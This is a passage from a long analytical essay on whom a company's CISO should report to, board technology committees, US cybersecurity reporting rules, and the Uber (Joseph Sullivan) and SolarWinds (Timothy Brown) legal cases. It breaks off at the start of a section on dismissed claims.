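Articles about reporting lines often repeat that companies have less downtime and smaller losses when the CISO doesn't report to the CIO. CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) cited a survey with figures for both. Companies where the CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those where the CISO reported to the chief executive. The column was responding to John Pescatore, a security analyst who saw "zero real-world correlation" between having the CISO report to the CIO and the quality of a company's security. The retailer Target had just hired a CISO to work under its CIO, after thieves stole data from 40 million payment cards.

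The survey was the *Global State of Information Security Survey 2014*, which the accounting and consulting firm PwC ran with *CIO* and *CSO* magazines. PwC's *Defending yesterday* reports that more than 9,600 executives in 115 countries answered it online between February and April 2013. PwC, which sells security advice, e-mailed invitations to its own clients and to the magazines' readers, so the sample is large but not necessarily representative. The losses are self-reported, and a finance chief and a security manager at the same company might give quite different figures.

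The bigger problem is company size. CISOs at small companies more often report to the chief executive, and small companies have less to lose. Suppose that large companies lose $3 million a year to attacks and small ones lose $1 million, whoever the CISO's boss is. If 70% of the companies with a CISO under the chief executive are small, their average loss is $1.6 million. If only a third of the companies with a CISO under the CIO are small, their average loss is about $2.33 million. That is 46% higher, the same difference as in the column, even though the reporting line has no effect in this example. The respondents' companies did vary widely in size, and PwC reports that 39% of respondents came from companies with revenue of at least $500 million. The column doesn't mention any adjustment for size or give the number of respondents in each group.

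PwC's comparisons of "leaders" with other companies don't isolate the effect of the reporting line either. In one edition, also titled *Defending Yesterday* (2013), a leader had to have, among other things, an overall security strategy and a CISO who reported to the chief executive, the finance chief, the operating chief, the risk officer or the legal counsel. If leaders lose less money, the comparison can't show which of these features is responsible.

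Forrester's more recent figures have similar problems. Among respondents with a security chief under the chief executive or the board, 19% estimated that they had suffered three to five breaches, compared with 29% where the security chief was in IT and 27% where another executive was in charge. Forrester presents this as evidence that the first group has fewer breaches, but the summary gives only that one range, so some of the first group could have had six or more. These surveys fit the view that a security chief does better outside IT, but they are too weak to justify a reorganization because they would look much the same if the reporting line made no difference.

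### Executives who understand technology

Research on the executives around the CISO is better. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) covers the years 2003 to 2008. It found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach, as were companies that paid their IT executives higher salaries.

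*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021), which covers 2005 to 2017, linked fewer breaches to IT expertise in chief executives and finance chiefs, and to having a CIO in the top team. Companies whose finance chief had a background in IT reported fewer breaches overall, and fewer involving employees' information or an outside attacker. For chief executives, there was some evidence that the difference was greatest for breaches of consumer information. The results held in comparisons of otherwise similar companies.

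An earlier conference paper by the same researchers (Haislip and colleagues, 2017) found more reported breaches under technically trained chief executives, but that result was fragile. The paper's percentages imply only about 12 breaches at companies with such a chief executive and about four at companies with a technically trained finance chief. Neither result reached the usual 5% level of significance when the researchers tested it alone. The 2021 paper covers four more years and deserves more weight, though it still counts only reported breaches.

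Company size may also matter. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. A chief executive's IT experience and directors' ties to technology companies each reduced the likelihood of a breach at the larger companies compared with the smaller ones, and the effect was stronger when a company had both.

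None of these papers examines whom the CISO reports to, but they cast doubt on the idea that a CIO is always a bad boss for a CISO. If companies with a CIO in the top team really have fewer breaches, a CISO who works for that CIO may be better off than one who works for a risk officer three levels down. A board choosing between the two should ask which one the chief executive listens to and which one can follow a technical argument.

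### Board technology committees

Some boards have a separate committee for technology. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach between 2005 and 2014. Newer committees and attacks from outside accounted for most of the difference, and companies with long-established committees were less likely to be breached. Share prices also fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee, which suggests that investors valued them.

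The 2017 paper by Haislip and colleagues also linked technology committees to more reported breaches. The odds were almost three times as high at companies with a committee, after the researchers accounted for size and other differences. They interpreted the increase as better detection. Higgs and colleagues found that established committees went with fewer breaches, but Haislip and colleagues did not separate committees by age. The agreement between the papers' main results is weaker support than two independent studies would provide, because Pinsker worked on both and the years they cover overlap almost entirely.

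The second paper also depends on a handful of breaches. It includes 230 firm-years with a technology committee, and its percentages imply that only five of them had a reported breach, a rate of 2.2% compared with 1.3% in firm-years without one. If two of those five breaches had never become public, the rates would have been the same. No breaches were reported where a company had both a committee and a technically trained chief executive or finance chief. Haislip and colleagues take this as a sign of successful prevention, but there were at most 40 such firm-years, and even at the 2.2% rate one would expect less than one breach.

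A technology committee could be associated with more reported breaches because it helps the company notice them. *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) offers some support for this, with preliminary results showing that public companies breached between 2010 and 2021 identified the breach faster if they had such a committee. Boards may also create committees because of a breach, which would explain why the newer committees looked worst. A company that does so has a new committee at a time when intruders often still know its weak points.

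Frank tried to separate these explanations in *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, using a much larger sample of 70,606 firm-years from 2004 to 2021, including 1,080 breaches. Simple comparisons between companies linked most kinds of board expertise and specialized committees to more breaches. Frank then compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as its industry, and found that companies had fewer breaches when they had a cybersecurity committee. This is the most encouraging result for board committees, but it may overstate their value. Breaches are rare, so a company that creates a committee right after one will usually have fewer breaches the next year, even if the committee has no effect.

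Directors who know about breaches may not make a company more open about them. Gao measured how closely directors were connected to companies that had already suffered a breach. Companies whose directors had stronger connections took longer to notify the SEC after a breach had become public elsewhere. Gao suggests that these boards investigate more carefully first. They may also have learned how much a disclosure can hurt.

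### What the rules require

US rules give considerable detail on what the board should hear, but they mostly leave companies to decide whom the CISO reports to.

New York's regulation for financial firms has the most detailed requirements of the three main rules. Besides submitting the annual written report, the CISO must promptly tell the senior governing body about significant incidents and major changes to the security program. Since November 2024, that body has also had to review management's reports regularly, confirm that management has given the program enough resources, and understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though it may rely on advisers. A board that has never asked whether the CISO has enough staff would struggle to show that it confirmed the program had enough resources.

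The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers many financial businesses that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. They must appoint a "qualified individual", who may work for an outside company, to run their security program. Since June 2023 this person has had to report in writing to the board at least once a year. If there is no board, the report goes to a senior officer responsible for the program. The report must cover the state of the program and important matters such as test results, security incidents and recommended changes. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers do not have to make the report.

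The SEC's rule applies to public companies in every industry but requires only disclosure. In its annual report, a company must describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, name any committee responsible and explain how the directors learn about the risk. It must also say which managers handle the risk, what expertise they have and whether they report to the board. It doesn't have to appoint a CISO or name the CISO's boss, which helps explain why barely half of the companies that Material Incidents examined did so. The rule is also the most likely to change, because the financial trade associations have asked for it to be repealed or narrowed.

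A company can follow all three rules and still leave its directors badly informed. The rules don't give the CISO a right to meet the directors alone or stop the CISO's boss from editing a report before the board sees it, so the company has to decide both matters itself.

### Powers to settle in writing

The evidence doesn't favor one reporting line, so a company should focus less on whom the CISO reports to and more on what the CISO can do when that boss says no. Albany CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a supporting IANS survey of how boards work with CISOs. The survey suggests that good oversight depends less on how often the CISO reports than on the depth of the discussion and on clear rules about who decides what. It measured opinions rather than breaches, but a company can clarify those rules at little expense.

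A company should first write down who may accept a risk. It might let the CIO postpone an ordinary fix for 30 days, but require the chief executive's signature to leave a critical flaw open for longer. The board's committee would receive a list of these decisions each quarter. This arrangement keeps small disputes away from the chief executive, and the executive who accepts a serious risk can't later claim that the CISO never mentioned it.

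The CISO's boss can still set the security budget, but the directors should see what the CISO asked for, what the company approved and which risks remain as a result. More than half of the CISOs in the latest IANS survey said they could no longer fully manage everything in their job, so any new duty should come with the money and staff to carry it out. If the CISO stays in IT, the company should change the CIO's bonus so that it no longer rewards postponing repairs. The CISO's bonus should not depend on a low number of reported incidents.

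The CISO should also have a scheduled session with the directors or their committee at every meeting, without other executives present. If the CISO has to request a session, the request looks like an accusation, and most people will put it off until the problem is very serious. The directors can use the time to ask whether anyone changed the CISO's report, and which risk the CISO would fix first with more money. Between meetings, the CISO should be able to call the committee's chair without asking permission. A dotted reporting line to the chair does little good if the CISO's boss can punish the CISO for using it.

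The company needs to limit the power of the CISO's boss to fire the CISO. Internal audit offers a model, since the profession's standards give the board a say in appointing and removing the chief auditor. A company could require a board committee's consent before anyone dismisses the CISO, cuts their pay or demotes them, and let the CISO speak to the committee first. This would make it harder for an executive to get rid of a CISO for telling the directors something they needed to know. The committee could still agree to dismiss a CISO who does the job badly.

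## Responding to a breach during a government inquiry: the Uber case

Joseph Sullivan had more standing than most security chiefs. He had prosecuted computer crime for the Department of Justice, had direct access to Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and in August 2016 became a deputy general counsel as well as chief security officer. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal agency's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. He was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

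The jury convicted Sullivan of two crimes for what he did to hide the theft over the following year, while the FTC was investigating Uber's security. It did not convict him of letting the hackers in or of paying them. Judge McKeown (2025) set out the facts in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, writing for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An appeals court reads the evidence in the prosecution's favor when a defendant argues that it was too weak, and Sullivan disputes parts of the resulting account.

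### From the first breach to the dismissal

In 2014, a hacker found an access key in code posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The hacker used it to get into Uber's private storage on Amazon Web Services and download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began to investigate Uber's security and whether the company had deceived the public about it.

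Uber hired Sullivan in April 2015. The next month, the FTC sent Uber a formal demand for information that covered any other unauthorized access to users' personal data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. No federal law required companies in general to report breaches. Uber had to tell the FTC about a new one because of this investigation.

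Sullivan helped Uber respond to the FTC's inquiry. He gave the agency's staff a presentation, supervised at least two of the company's official statements, and testified under oath on November 4, 2016 about matters that included encryption. His lawyers say nobody has ever suggested that he was less than truthful in the presentation or the testimony.

Ten days later, hackers e-mailed Sullivan to say they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money. They had broken into Uber's private GitHub account in October, found more Amazon keys in the code, and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Prosecutors said the theft included about 57 million users' records in total. The method was almost the same as in 2014. Sullivan's team saw the problem at once, noting in its incident log that he "was just deposed on this specific topic" and that the news might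 "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC.

Sullivan could have responded lawfully without contacting the FTC himself, by giving the general counsel and the lawyers handling the inquiry a full account so that Uber could update its answers. McKeown found that he never told the general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. Prosecutors say he kept the breach from every lawyer handling or overseeing the FTC matter. His lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the in-house lawyer who managed the matter knew. Even if they are right, that doesn't explain why he misled colleagues about telling the general counsel.

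He also told a subordinate that the news could not get out. The story outside the security group was to be that "this investigation does not exist." Secrecy is normal in the first days of an incident, because a leak may push the thieves to publish what they took, but the people who answer a regulator's questions still have to be told.

Uber next had to decide how to deal with the hackers. Like many technology companies, it had a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In its first 100 days, the public program had led to fixes for more than 160 flaws and paid out over $345,000, or roughly $2,000 a flaw. The usual maximum was $10,000. Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that once the team knew driver's license numbers were involved, Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark then developed a theory that Uber could avoid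 the duty to disclose by treating the hackers as its own agents.

In December 2016, Uber paid the two hackers $100,000 in bitcoin without knowing who they were. They signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the intrusion as research, and promised to delete the data and never discuss the matter without Uber's permission. The agreement also falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that this wording was Sullivan's idea, and that Sullivan told him it would stay when Clark pointed out the mistake. In January 2017, Uber identified the two men and had them sign again in their real names.

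Uber could have paid to have the data deleted without committing either crime in this case. To do so honestly, it needed to record the payment as a response to extortion, describe the theft accurately in the agreement, and tell the FTC. A promise not to publish the data would have protected the drivers, but this agreement also barred the hackers from talking even to the authorities.

Uber meanwhile kept negotiating with the FTC. McKeown found that Sullivan left old statements uncorrected and signed off on new ones saying that Uber's private data at Amazon was encrypted, although the theft had shown that some of it wasn't. He also learned during the negotiations that the FTC was relying on false information from Uber, and he alerted nobody, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. Uber reached a preliminary settlement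 while the FTC still knew nothing of the second breach. (Both press releases date this to summer 2016, which must be a slip, since the breach came later.)

At this stage Sullivan needed to refuse his approval and tell the lawyers why. His defense is that he never lied to the FTC. Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds (2023), in *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan*, complained that prosecutors blamed him for failing to edit documents he hadn't drafted, signed or, in some cases, read. That is a fair answer for any document he never saw, but not for a statement he approved and knew to be wrong.

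Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as chief executive in the fall of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but said that the hackers had downloaded no data, misstated when Uber had paid them, and left out the size of the breach and of the payment. Prosecutors say he also removed any mention of the stolen personal data from a summary that one of his staff had drafted, and lied to the outside lawyers investigating the incident. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach in November 2017. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of the settlement and drew up a new one with more reporting duties.

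### The evidence of obstruction

The obstruction statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1505, carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a federal agency had a proceeding pending, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he "intentionally endeavored corruptly" to influence, obstruct or impede it. The first two elements were easy to prove because the FTC's investigation was open and he had just testified in it.

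The third element depended on Sullivan's purpose. The trial judge, William Orrick, told the jury that acting corruptly means acting with an improper purpose, which can include making a misleading statement or withholding information. Even a failed attempt is enough. Obstruction had to be a substantial aim of Sullivan's, but it didn't have to be his only or main one. He could therefore have wanted to protect the drivers' data and still be guilty if he also meant to keep the FTC from learning of the theft.

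Some of the evidence about Sullivan's purpose was ambiguous. One of Uber's former lawyers testified that Sullivan had described the $100,000 as essentially meant to spare the company embarrassment. Companies often pay for that reason, and doing so doesn't by itself obstruct an agency. The log was more damaging because in it the team compared the breach with what Sullivan had told the FTC. Together with the false wording in the agreement and the later statements about encryption, the log gave the jury good reason to conclude that he was hiding the theft from the FTC, among others.

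### Causing a company to withhold information

Sullivan argued that a person can't commit a crime by staying silent unless he has a legal duty to speak, and that any duty to inform the FTC belonged to Uber. Orrick refused his request to tell the jury that it could convict him of obstruction for withholding information only if it found that he had a duty to disclose it.

Prosecutors had a second route to a conviction. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), someone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself can be punished as if he had done it. The Ninth Circuit had already applied this provision to a man who caused a political campaign to file false records. The campaign's duty to report was enough for the provision to apply, even though he had no such duty himself.

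The same reasoning applies to Uber. Uber owed the FTC the information, as Sullivan conceded, and didn't provide it. The jury could find that he willfully caused this failure by keeping the facts from the general counsel and approving statements that left them out. If so, he is as guilty as if the duty to disclose had been his own.

Notifying regulators is usually the legal department's job, but an officer who deliberately keeps the facts from that department may be responsible for what the company fails to report. Sullivan's lawyers stress that disclosure was the legal department's decision. That argument is weaker because Sullivan was himself a deputy general counsel, even though his security post was outside the legal department.

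McKeown did not decide whether Sullivan's own silence could be obstruction if he had no personal duty to speak. The judges held that the lack of a jury instruction on this point made no difference, because jurors who found that he had withheld information to influence the FTC would realistically also have found that he had willfully caused Uber to break its duty.

That conclusion is easier to accept for Sullivan than for many employees. Acting corruptly required only an improper purpose, whereas Orrick told the jury that acting willfully meant knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A junior engineer who hid a breach to protect the team might have an improper purpose without knowing that the law was involved. Sullivan could hardly claim such ignorance, since he was a former federal prosecutor and had testified to the FTC ten days before he heard of the breach. The Ninth Circuit has not settled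 the legal question, so another trial judge could refuse the same instruction in a case where it matters more.

### Why silence alone is not misprision

Misprision of a felony carries up to three years in prison. The government must prove that someone else committed and completed a federal felony, that the defendant had full knowledge of it, that he failed to notify the authorities, and that he took an affirmative step to conceal it.

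The last requirement, an affirmative act of concealment, protects security chiefs in general. Nearly every hack is a felony, so if silence were enough to convict, any security chief who learned of a hack and didn't report it to the authorities could go to prison. The statute punishes a person who both conceals the felony and does not report it. McKeown's one-sentence summary of the crime could mislead a reader because it puts "or" between the two, but Orrick told the jury that it had to find an affirmative act.

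A security chief who discovers an intrusion, fixes the vulnerability and tells nobody outside the company hasn't committed misprision, though the company may have broken a state notification law. Misprision requires an affirmative act of concealment, such as having someone write a false incident report to hide the crime from investigators. In Sullivan's case, Orrick pointed to the payment and the hackers' promise of silence. Misprision doesn't require a pending investigation, so an officer can commit it even if no regulator is questioning the company.

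Prosecutors relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to prove the underlying felony. It covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Both hackers had pleaded guilty in 2019, and one testified at the trial. Sullivan objected to the jury seeing that hacker's plea agreement, because jurors might treat one person's guilty plea as proof against another. The appeals judges allowed it because Sullivan and the hacker faced different charges, prosecutors had to prove the hacker's crime, and Orrick had warned the jury about how to use the document.

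The full knowledge requirement is demanding in the Ninth Circuit, where a defendant must know that the other person's crime carries more than a year in prison, though not the exact term. Sullivan's background made this unusually easy to prove. He had worked in a federal computer hacking unit and had helped prosecute a case under the same act, in which he signed a plea agreement listing a maximum sentence of five years.

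### Authorizing an intrusion after it has happened

Sullivan's main defense to the misprision charge was that Uber had authorized the hackers' access. He argued that a computer's owner decides who may use it, and that Uber, with its chief executive's approval, had accepted the two men into its bug bounty program. If their access was authorized, he had no felony to conceal.

McKeown rejected this argument because of the statute's wording. "Without authorization" modifies the verb "accesses," so the person must have permission at the time of access. The hackers had none in October 2016, and an agreement signed in December couldn't grant it retroactively.

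Sullivan's fallback was that he had believed the agreement made the access legal, and so lacked full knowledge of a felony. This argument is better because misprision depends on what the defendant knew. He could also point to Clark, who testified to advising the team that it could treat the incident as a bug bounty if it secured the data, made sure nobody else had it and obtained a non-disclosure agreement.

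The agreement was the strongest evidence against Sullivan. If he had believed that it could legalize the theft, he would have wanted it to describe the theft accurately. Instead, it stated that no theft had occurred. A year later, he was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an e-mail to Khosrowshahi. Clark's advice also counts for less than it seems to, because Clark worked for Sullivan, who overruled him when he objected to the false wording. Sullivan later said he should have demanded that Clark bring in another lawyer.

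### The fear for bug bounty programs

Bug bounty programs rely on trust between companies and the strangers who probe their systems. Sullivan's lawyers said that no researcher had ever been convicted of hacking in circumstances like these, and warned of "a frightening precedent" for security staff. A company may want to forgive someone who reported a serious flaw but broke the program's rules. After this decision, it can promise not to sue, but it can't retroactively make the access legal.

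McKeown answered that Sullivan's reading would put honest researchers in more danger. If a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively, and a researcher who had followed the rules might later become a criminal. The reading would also help extortionists, who could steal data and then demand both a ransom and a change in the program's terms that made the theft legal.

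This answer is convincing about permission granted afterwards, but the judges expressly left open whether a program can authorize researchers in advance. Their test suggests that it can, because published rules permitting a certain kind of testing are already in force when the researcher gains access. A researcher who follows such rules therefore has a good argument, though this court has not ruled on it.

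The Uber payment also had little in common with an ordinary bounty. The hackers downloaded hundreds of thousands of license numbers, demanded money to delete them, and received ten times the usual maximum. Prosecutors say Sullivan knew they were extorting other companies. The hackers later broke into Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data. A company can guard against a similar mistake by treating any report that comes with a threat as a suspected crime and by requiring the general counsel's approval for any payment above the published limit.

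### The missing instruction on a nexus

Sullivan's most serious legal objection concerned the link, or nexus, between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had lied to an FBI agent, hoping to thwart a grand jury. The Court held that the link to the grand jury was too remote because the agent might not have testified to it. Under the statute in that case, the defendant's conduct must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding, and he must know that it is likely to. The Court later found similar limits in other obstruction laws.

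Sullivan asked Orrick to tell the jury that it had to find a nexus. Orrick refused because the Ninth Circuit had held in *United States v. Bhagat* (2006) that § 1505 needed no such instruction. On appeal, McKeown followed *Bhagat* and reasoned that the standard instructions already implied a nexus, because there was only one proceeding, Sullivan knew about it, and the jury had to find that he intended to obstruct it.

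The government began the appeal by defending *Bhagat*, but in May 2024 it told the judges that § 1505 does require a nexus, and it repeated that concession to the Supreme Court. Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, agreed with Sullivan on the requirement but argued that the jury had understood it without a separate instruction. They added that any mistake was harmless because the evidence of a nexus was overwhelming.

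Sullivan's lawyers replied that intent and likely effect are different. They are right, as *Aguilar* shows, because the man in that case did intend to obstruct the grand jury. In their *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), they also doubted that jurors had worked out for themselves a requirement that the government had said at trial did not exist.

It is less likely that the instruction would have changed the verdict. The defense's best evidence was testimony from the FTC's former lead lawyer on the case that the bug bounty program "wasn't particularly relevant" to the investigation. Uber hadn't told the FTC about more than 100 earlier bounties either. But this evidence was about the program rather than the breach. The FTC had asked about other unauthorized access to personal data, and the breach was a large example of it. When the FTC learned of the breach, it rewrote its complaint and replaced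 the settlement, which is good evidence that hiding the breach had affected the proceeding. The Ninth Circuit concluded that a rational jury could have found a nexus under either of the usual definitions, though it did not decide whether omitting the instruction would have been harmless.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Its *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons, and a denial does not endorse the lower court's reasoning. The regional appeals courts therefore still disagree about the nexus requirement. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has thrown out a banker's conviction under § 1505 because the jury received a faulty nexus instruction. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, also requires a nexus, while the Sixth sides with the Ninth. Sauer and colleagues suggested that courts might give clearer instructions now that the government accepts the requirement.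 But Sullivan's lawyers pointed out in June 2026 that the Ninth Circuit's model instructions still left it out and cited his case as a reason.

### The chief executive who was not charged

Kalanick learned of the breach about six hours after it came to light, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. Sullivan's lawyers say that Kalanick approved the bug bounty agreement, that 30 other employees knew of the incident, and that none of them suggested telling the FTC. At the sentencing hearing, Judge Orrick asked why prosecutors had charged only Sullivan and called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan." The prosecutor declined to address the question. Kalanick had written a letter in support of Sullivan but never appeared at the trial.

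Sullivan argued that he couldn't have caused Uber to withhold information about the breach because he had told Kalanick, then the chief executive. McKeown rejected the argument in a footnote, writing that it had no support in law and covered only part of what Sullivan was accused of hiding. Two people can both cause a company to withhold information, so Kalanick's approval might have made him a second defendant without making Sullivan innocent. It also can't excuse Sullivan for not informing the general counsel or for giving the next chief executive a false account.

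The objection is much stronger as a complaint about fairness. A security chief who informs the boss, gets approval and then stands trial alone has reason to feel like a scapegoat, and dozens of CISOs said this had happened to Sullivan. The number of people who knew also makes it harder to see the concealment as one man's scheme. The lesson for other security chiefs is that the chief executive's approval doesn't satisfy a duty the company owes to a regulator.

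### The sentence

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but on May 4, 2023, Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions on March 13, 2025. MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025) reported that Sullivan then asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over how a company handled a security incident. The court refused on November 12, 2025, and issued an amended opinion, which became final when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

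Orrick gave several reasons for leniency. The case was the first of its kind, and the prosecutor couldn't point to similar ones that had led to prison. The stolen data had never spread beyond the original hackers. Quartz reported that Orrick also noted Sullivan's past work protecting people from such crimes. *Ex-Uber Exec Gets Probation For Obstructing 2016 Hack* (Atkins, 2023) adds that he noted the case did not involve stealing money. Orrick put most weight on the case's novelty, telling Sullivan that he "got a break" because it was an unusual one-off, not because of what he had done or who he was.

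Orrick said at the hearing that the non-disclosure agreement "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem. Sullivan's lawyers told the Supreme Court that with this remark he had rejected the government's central theory, while the government answered that he had only observed how well the breach stayed hidden. The quoted words go further than the government admitted, and they are hard to reconcile with Orrick's ruling four months earlier that the agreement helped to prove misprision. But he never set the verdict aside, and he said at the same hearing that anyone who thought the case was about judgment calls did not understand it.

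Orrick had received 186 letters supporting Sullivan, at least one of them signed by more than 50 CISOs. Some suggested that security chiefs would be afraid to do their jobs if Sullivan went to prison. Orrick doubted that the writers knew the facts. He called the harm to the FTC and the public "very real" and said he would impose prison in a similar case tomorrow "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis." The Record also quotes his warning that people in future cases should expect to spend time in custody.

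Sullivan told the court that he had been a bad role model and should have fought for transparency. He said he now advises other CISOs to demand openness from their companies, and to quit if the company ignores them.

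## Making public statements about security: the SolarWinds case

In October 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud, mostly over what the company had told the public about its security before a breach. A jury had convicted Sullivan, by contrast, of hiding a breach. The SEC dropped the SolarWinds case after two years, and Brown never risked prison because the suit was civil. But *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Parker Poe, calls it the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a corporate executive. Many other security chiefs write or approve similar public statements about security.

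### The attack and Brown's position

SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Its main product, Orion, needs wide access to a customer's systems, which makes it valuable to an intruder. Hackers hid malicious code in Orion updates that SolarWinds released in the spring of 2020. Thousands of customers received the code, but the hackers entered only some of their networks, according to Gibson Dunn's *Dismissal of Much of SEC’s SolarWinds Complaint Has Potentially Broad Implications*, which attributes the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Federal agencies were among the victims. The attack, known as Sunburst, went undetected until December 2020, when the security company FireEye found the code while investigating a breach of its own network.

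Brown joined SolarWinds in 2017 and ran its information security group as vice president of security and architecture. He became CISO only after the attack, and he was not one of the officers who sign the company's annual reports. His lower title gave him little protection, because the case against him depended on what he knew and what he did with the company's public claims.

The most important of those claims were in the Security Statement, a page on the SolarWinds website that described how the company protected its systems. Business customers often ask a supplier dozens of security questions before they buy, and a page like this answers many of them. SolarWinds published the page nearly a year before its initial public offering in October 2018 and kept it up afterwards.

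### The public claims and the internal record

In its SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the agency set the Security Statement against what SolarWinds employees had written to each other. Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan drew on the same material in his opinion of July 18, 2024. Three of the contrasts show how the argument worked:

| Subject | What SolarWinds claimed in the Security Statement | What the SEC alleged |
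|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees could reach sensitive data only as far as their jobs required. | The company routinely gave employees administrator rights they did not need. Brown's 2019 presentation called access to critical systems and data "inappropriate." |
| Passwords | The company enforced complex passwords containing letters and numbers, and its policy covered all applicable systems. | In 2019 an outside researcher found that the password "solarwinds123" was public and opened a server used to distribute the company's software. |
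| Software development | The company followed a secure development process, with security checks at each stage. | In January 2018 an engineering manager told colleagues he had heard that the company did not do some of the things on the page, and that teams would begin adopting the process that year. |

The password "solarwinds123" contains letters and numbers, so it arguably met part of the stated password policy, but it was not complex. One bad password also doesn't prove that a company has no password policy, since any company with thousands of accounts will have some bad passwords. The SEC anticipated this objection and said its case was about weaknesses that SolarWinds had known of for years and that affected the whole company, not "isolated failures."

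In October 2018, the month of the share sale, Brown wrote in a presentation that the state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets." An engineer had warned that year that the remote access system was not very secure because people could connect from devices the company did not manage. The SEC alleged that the Sunburst hackers first got in that way in January 2019.

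Engelmayer had to assume that all of this was true because SolarWinds and Brown had asked him to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if proved, would break the law. Neither Engelmayer nor any other judge ever found that SolarWinds had poor security or that Brown had deceived anyone.

### The fraud claim that survived

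Securities fraud requires a false or misleading statement about something material to investors. Under the main antifraud rule, the SEC must also prove scienter, which is intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. Parts of a second statute, which covers the sale of securities, require only negligence. Unlike an investor who sues for damages, the SEC doesn't have to show that anybody relied on the statement or lost money because of it, so it didn't need to prove that weak passwords had caused Sunburst.

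Engelmayer allowed the fraud claims based on the Security Statement to go ahead against both SolarWinds and Brown. He found the passages about access and passwords sufficient, so he did not decide whether the passages on software development and other subjects could also support the claims. In passages quoted by Gibson Dunn, he described the alleged access problems as "long-standing, well-recognized within the company, and unrectified over time."

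SolarWinds argued that the page was for customers. Engelmayer answered that anyone could read it, including investors, and that security was central to a company selling network software to security-conscious buyers. Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* points out that text written for customers can therefore lead to a securities case once it is on a public website. Posting the page before it had public investors didn't protect SolarWinds either, because it had such investors for the two years before the attack came to light and could have corrected the page at any time in those years.

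### Brown's state of mind

The SEC argued that, given what Brown had seen, he either knew that the Security Statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. It had no message in which he admitted that the statement was false. But he had written the 2018 and 2019 presentations, and colleagues had sent him warnings about remote access and other problems. He had also promoted the Security Statement and sent it to customers. Engelmayer held that the complaint "amply" alleged scienter based on these allegations.

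The SEC alleged that Brown helped to produce and approve the text, but Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* stresses that he didn't draft it. That would have helped him with a jury, but it isn't a complete defense. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, not necessarily the person who wrote it. In 2019 it held that someone who knowingly passes on another person's false statement to investors can also commit fraud. A CISO who keeps sending customers a link to an old security page can't rely on the fact that a predecessor wrote it.

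A court deciding what a company intended usually looks for an employee whose knowledge counts as the company's. Engelmayer attributed Brown's scienter to SolarWinds because Brown was the senior person in charge of its security and was doing his job when he promoted the statement. SolarWinds could therefore be liable for fraud even if its chief executive had never read the statement or seen Brown's slides. The ruling gives the rest of management a strong reason to find out what the security chief knows. It also made many CISOs fear that their honest internal assessments would be used against them as evidence.

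### The claims that Engelmayer dismissed

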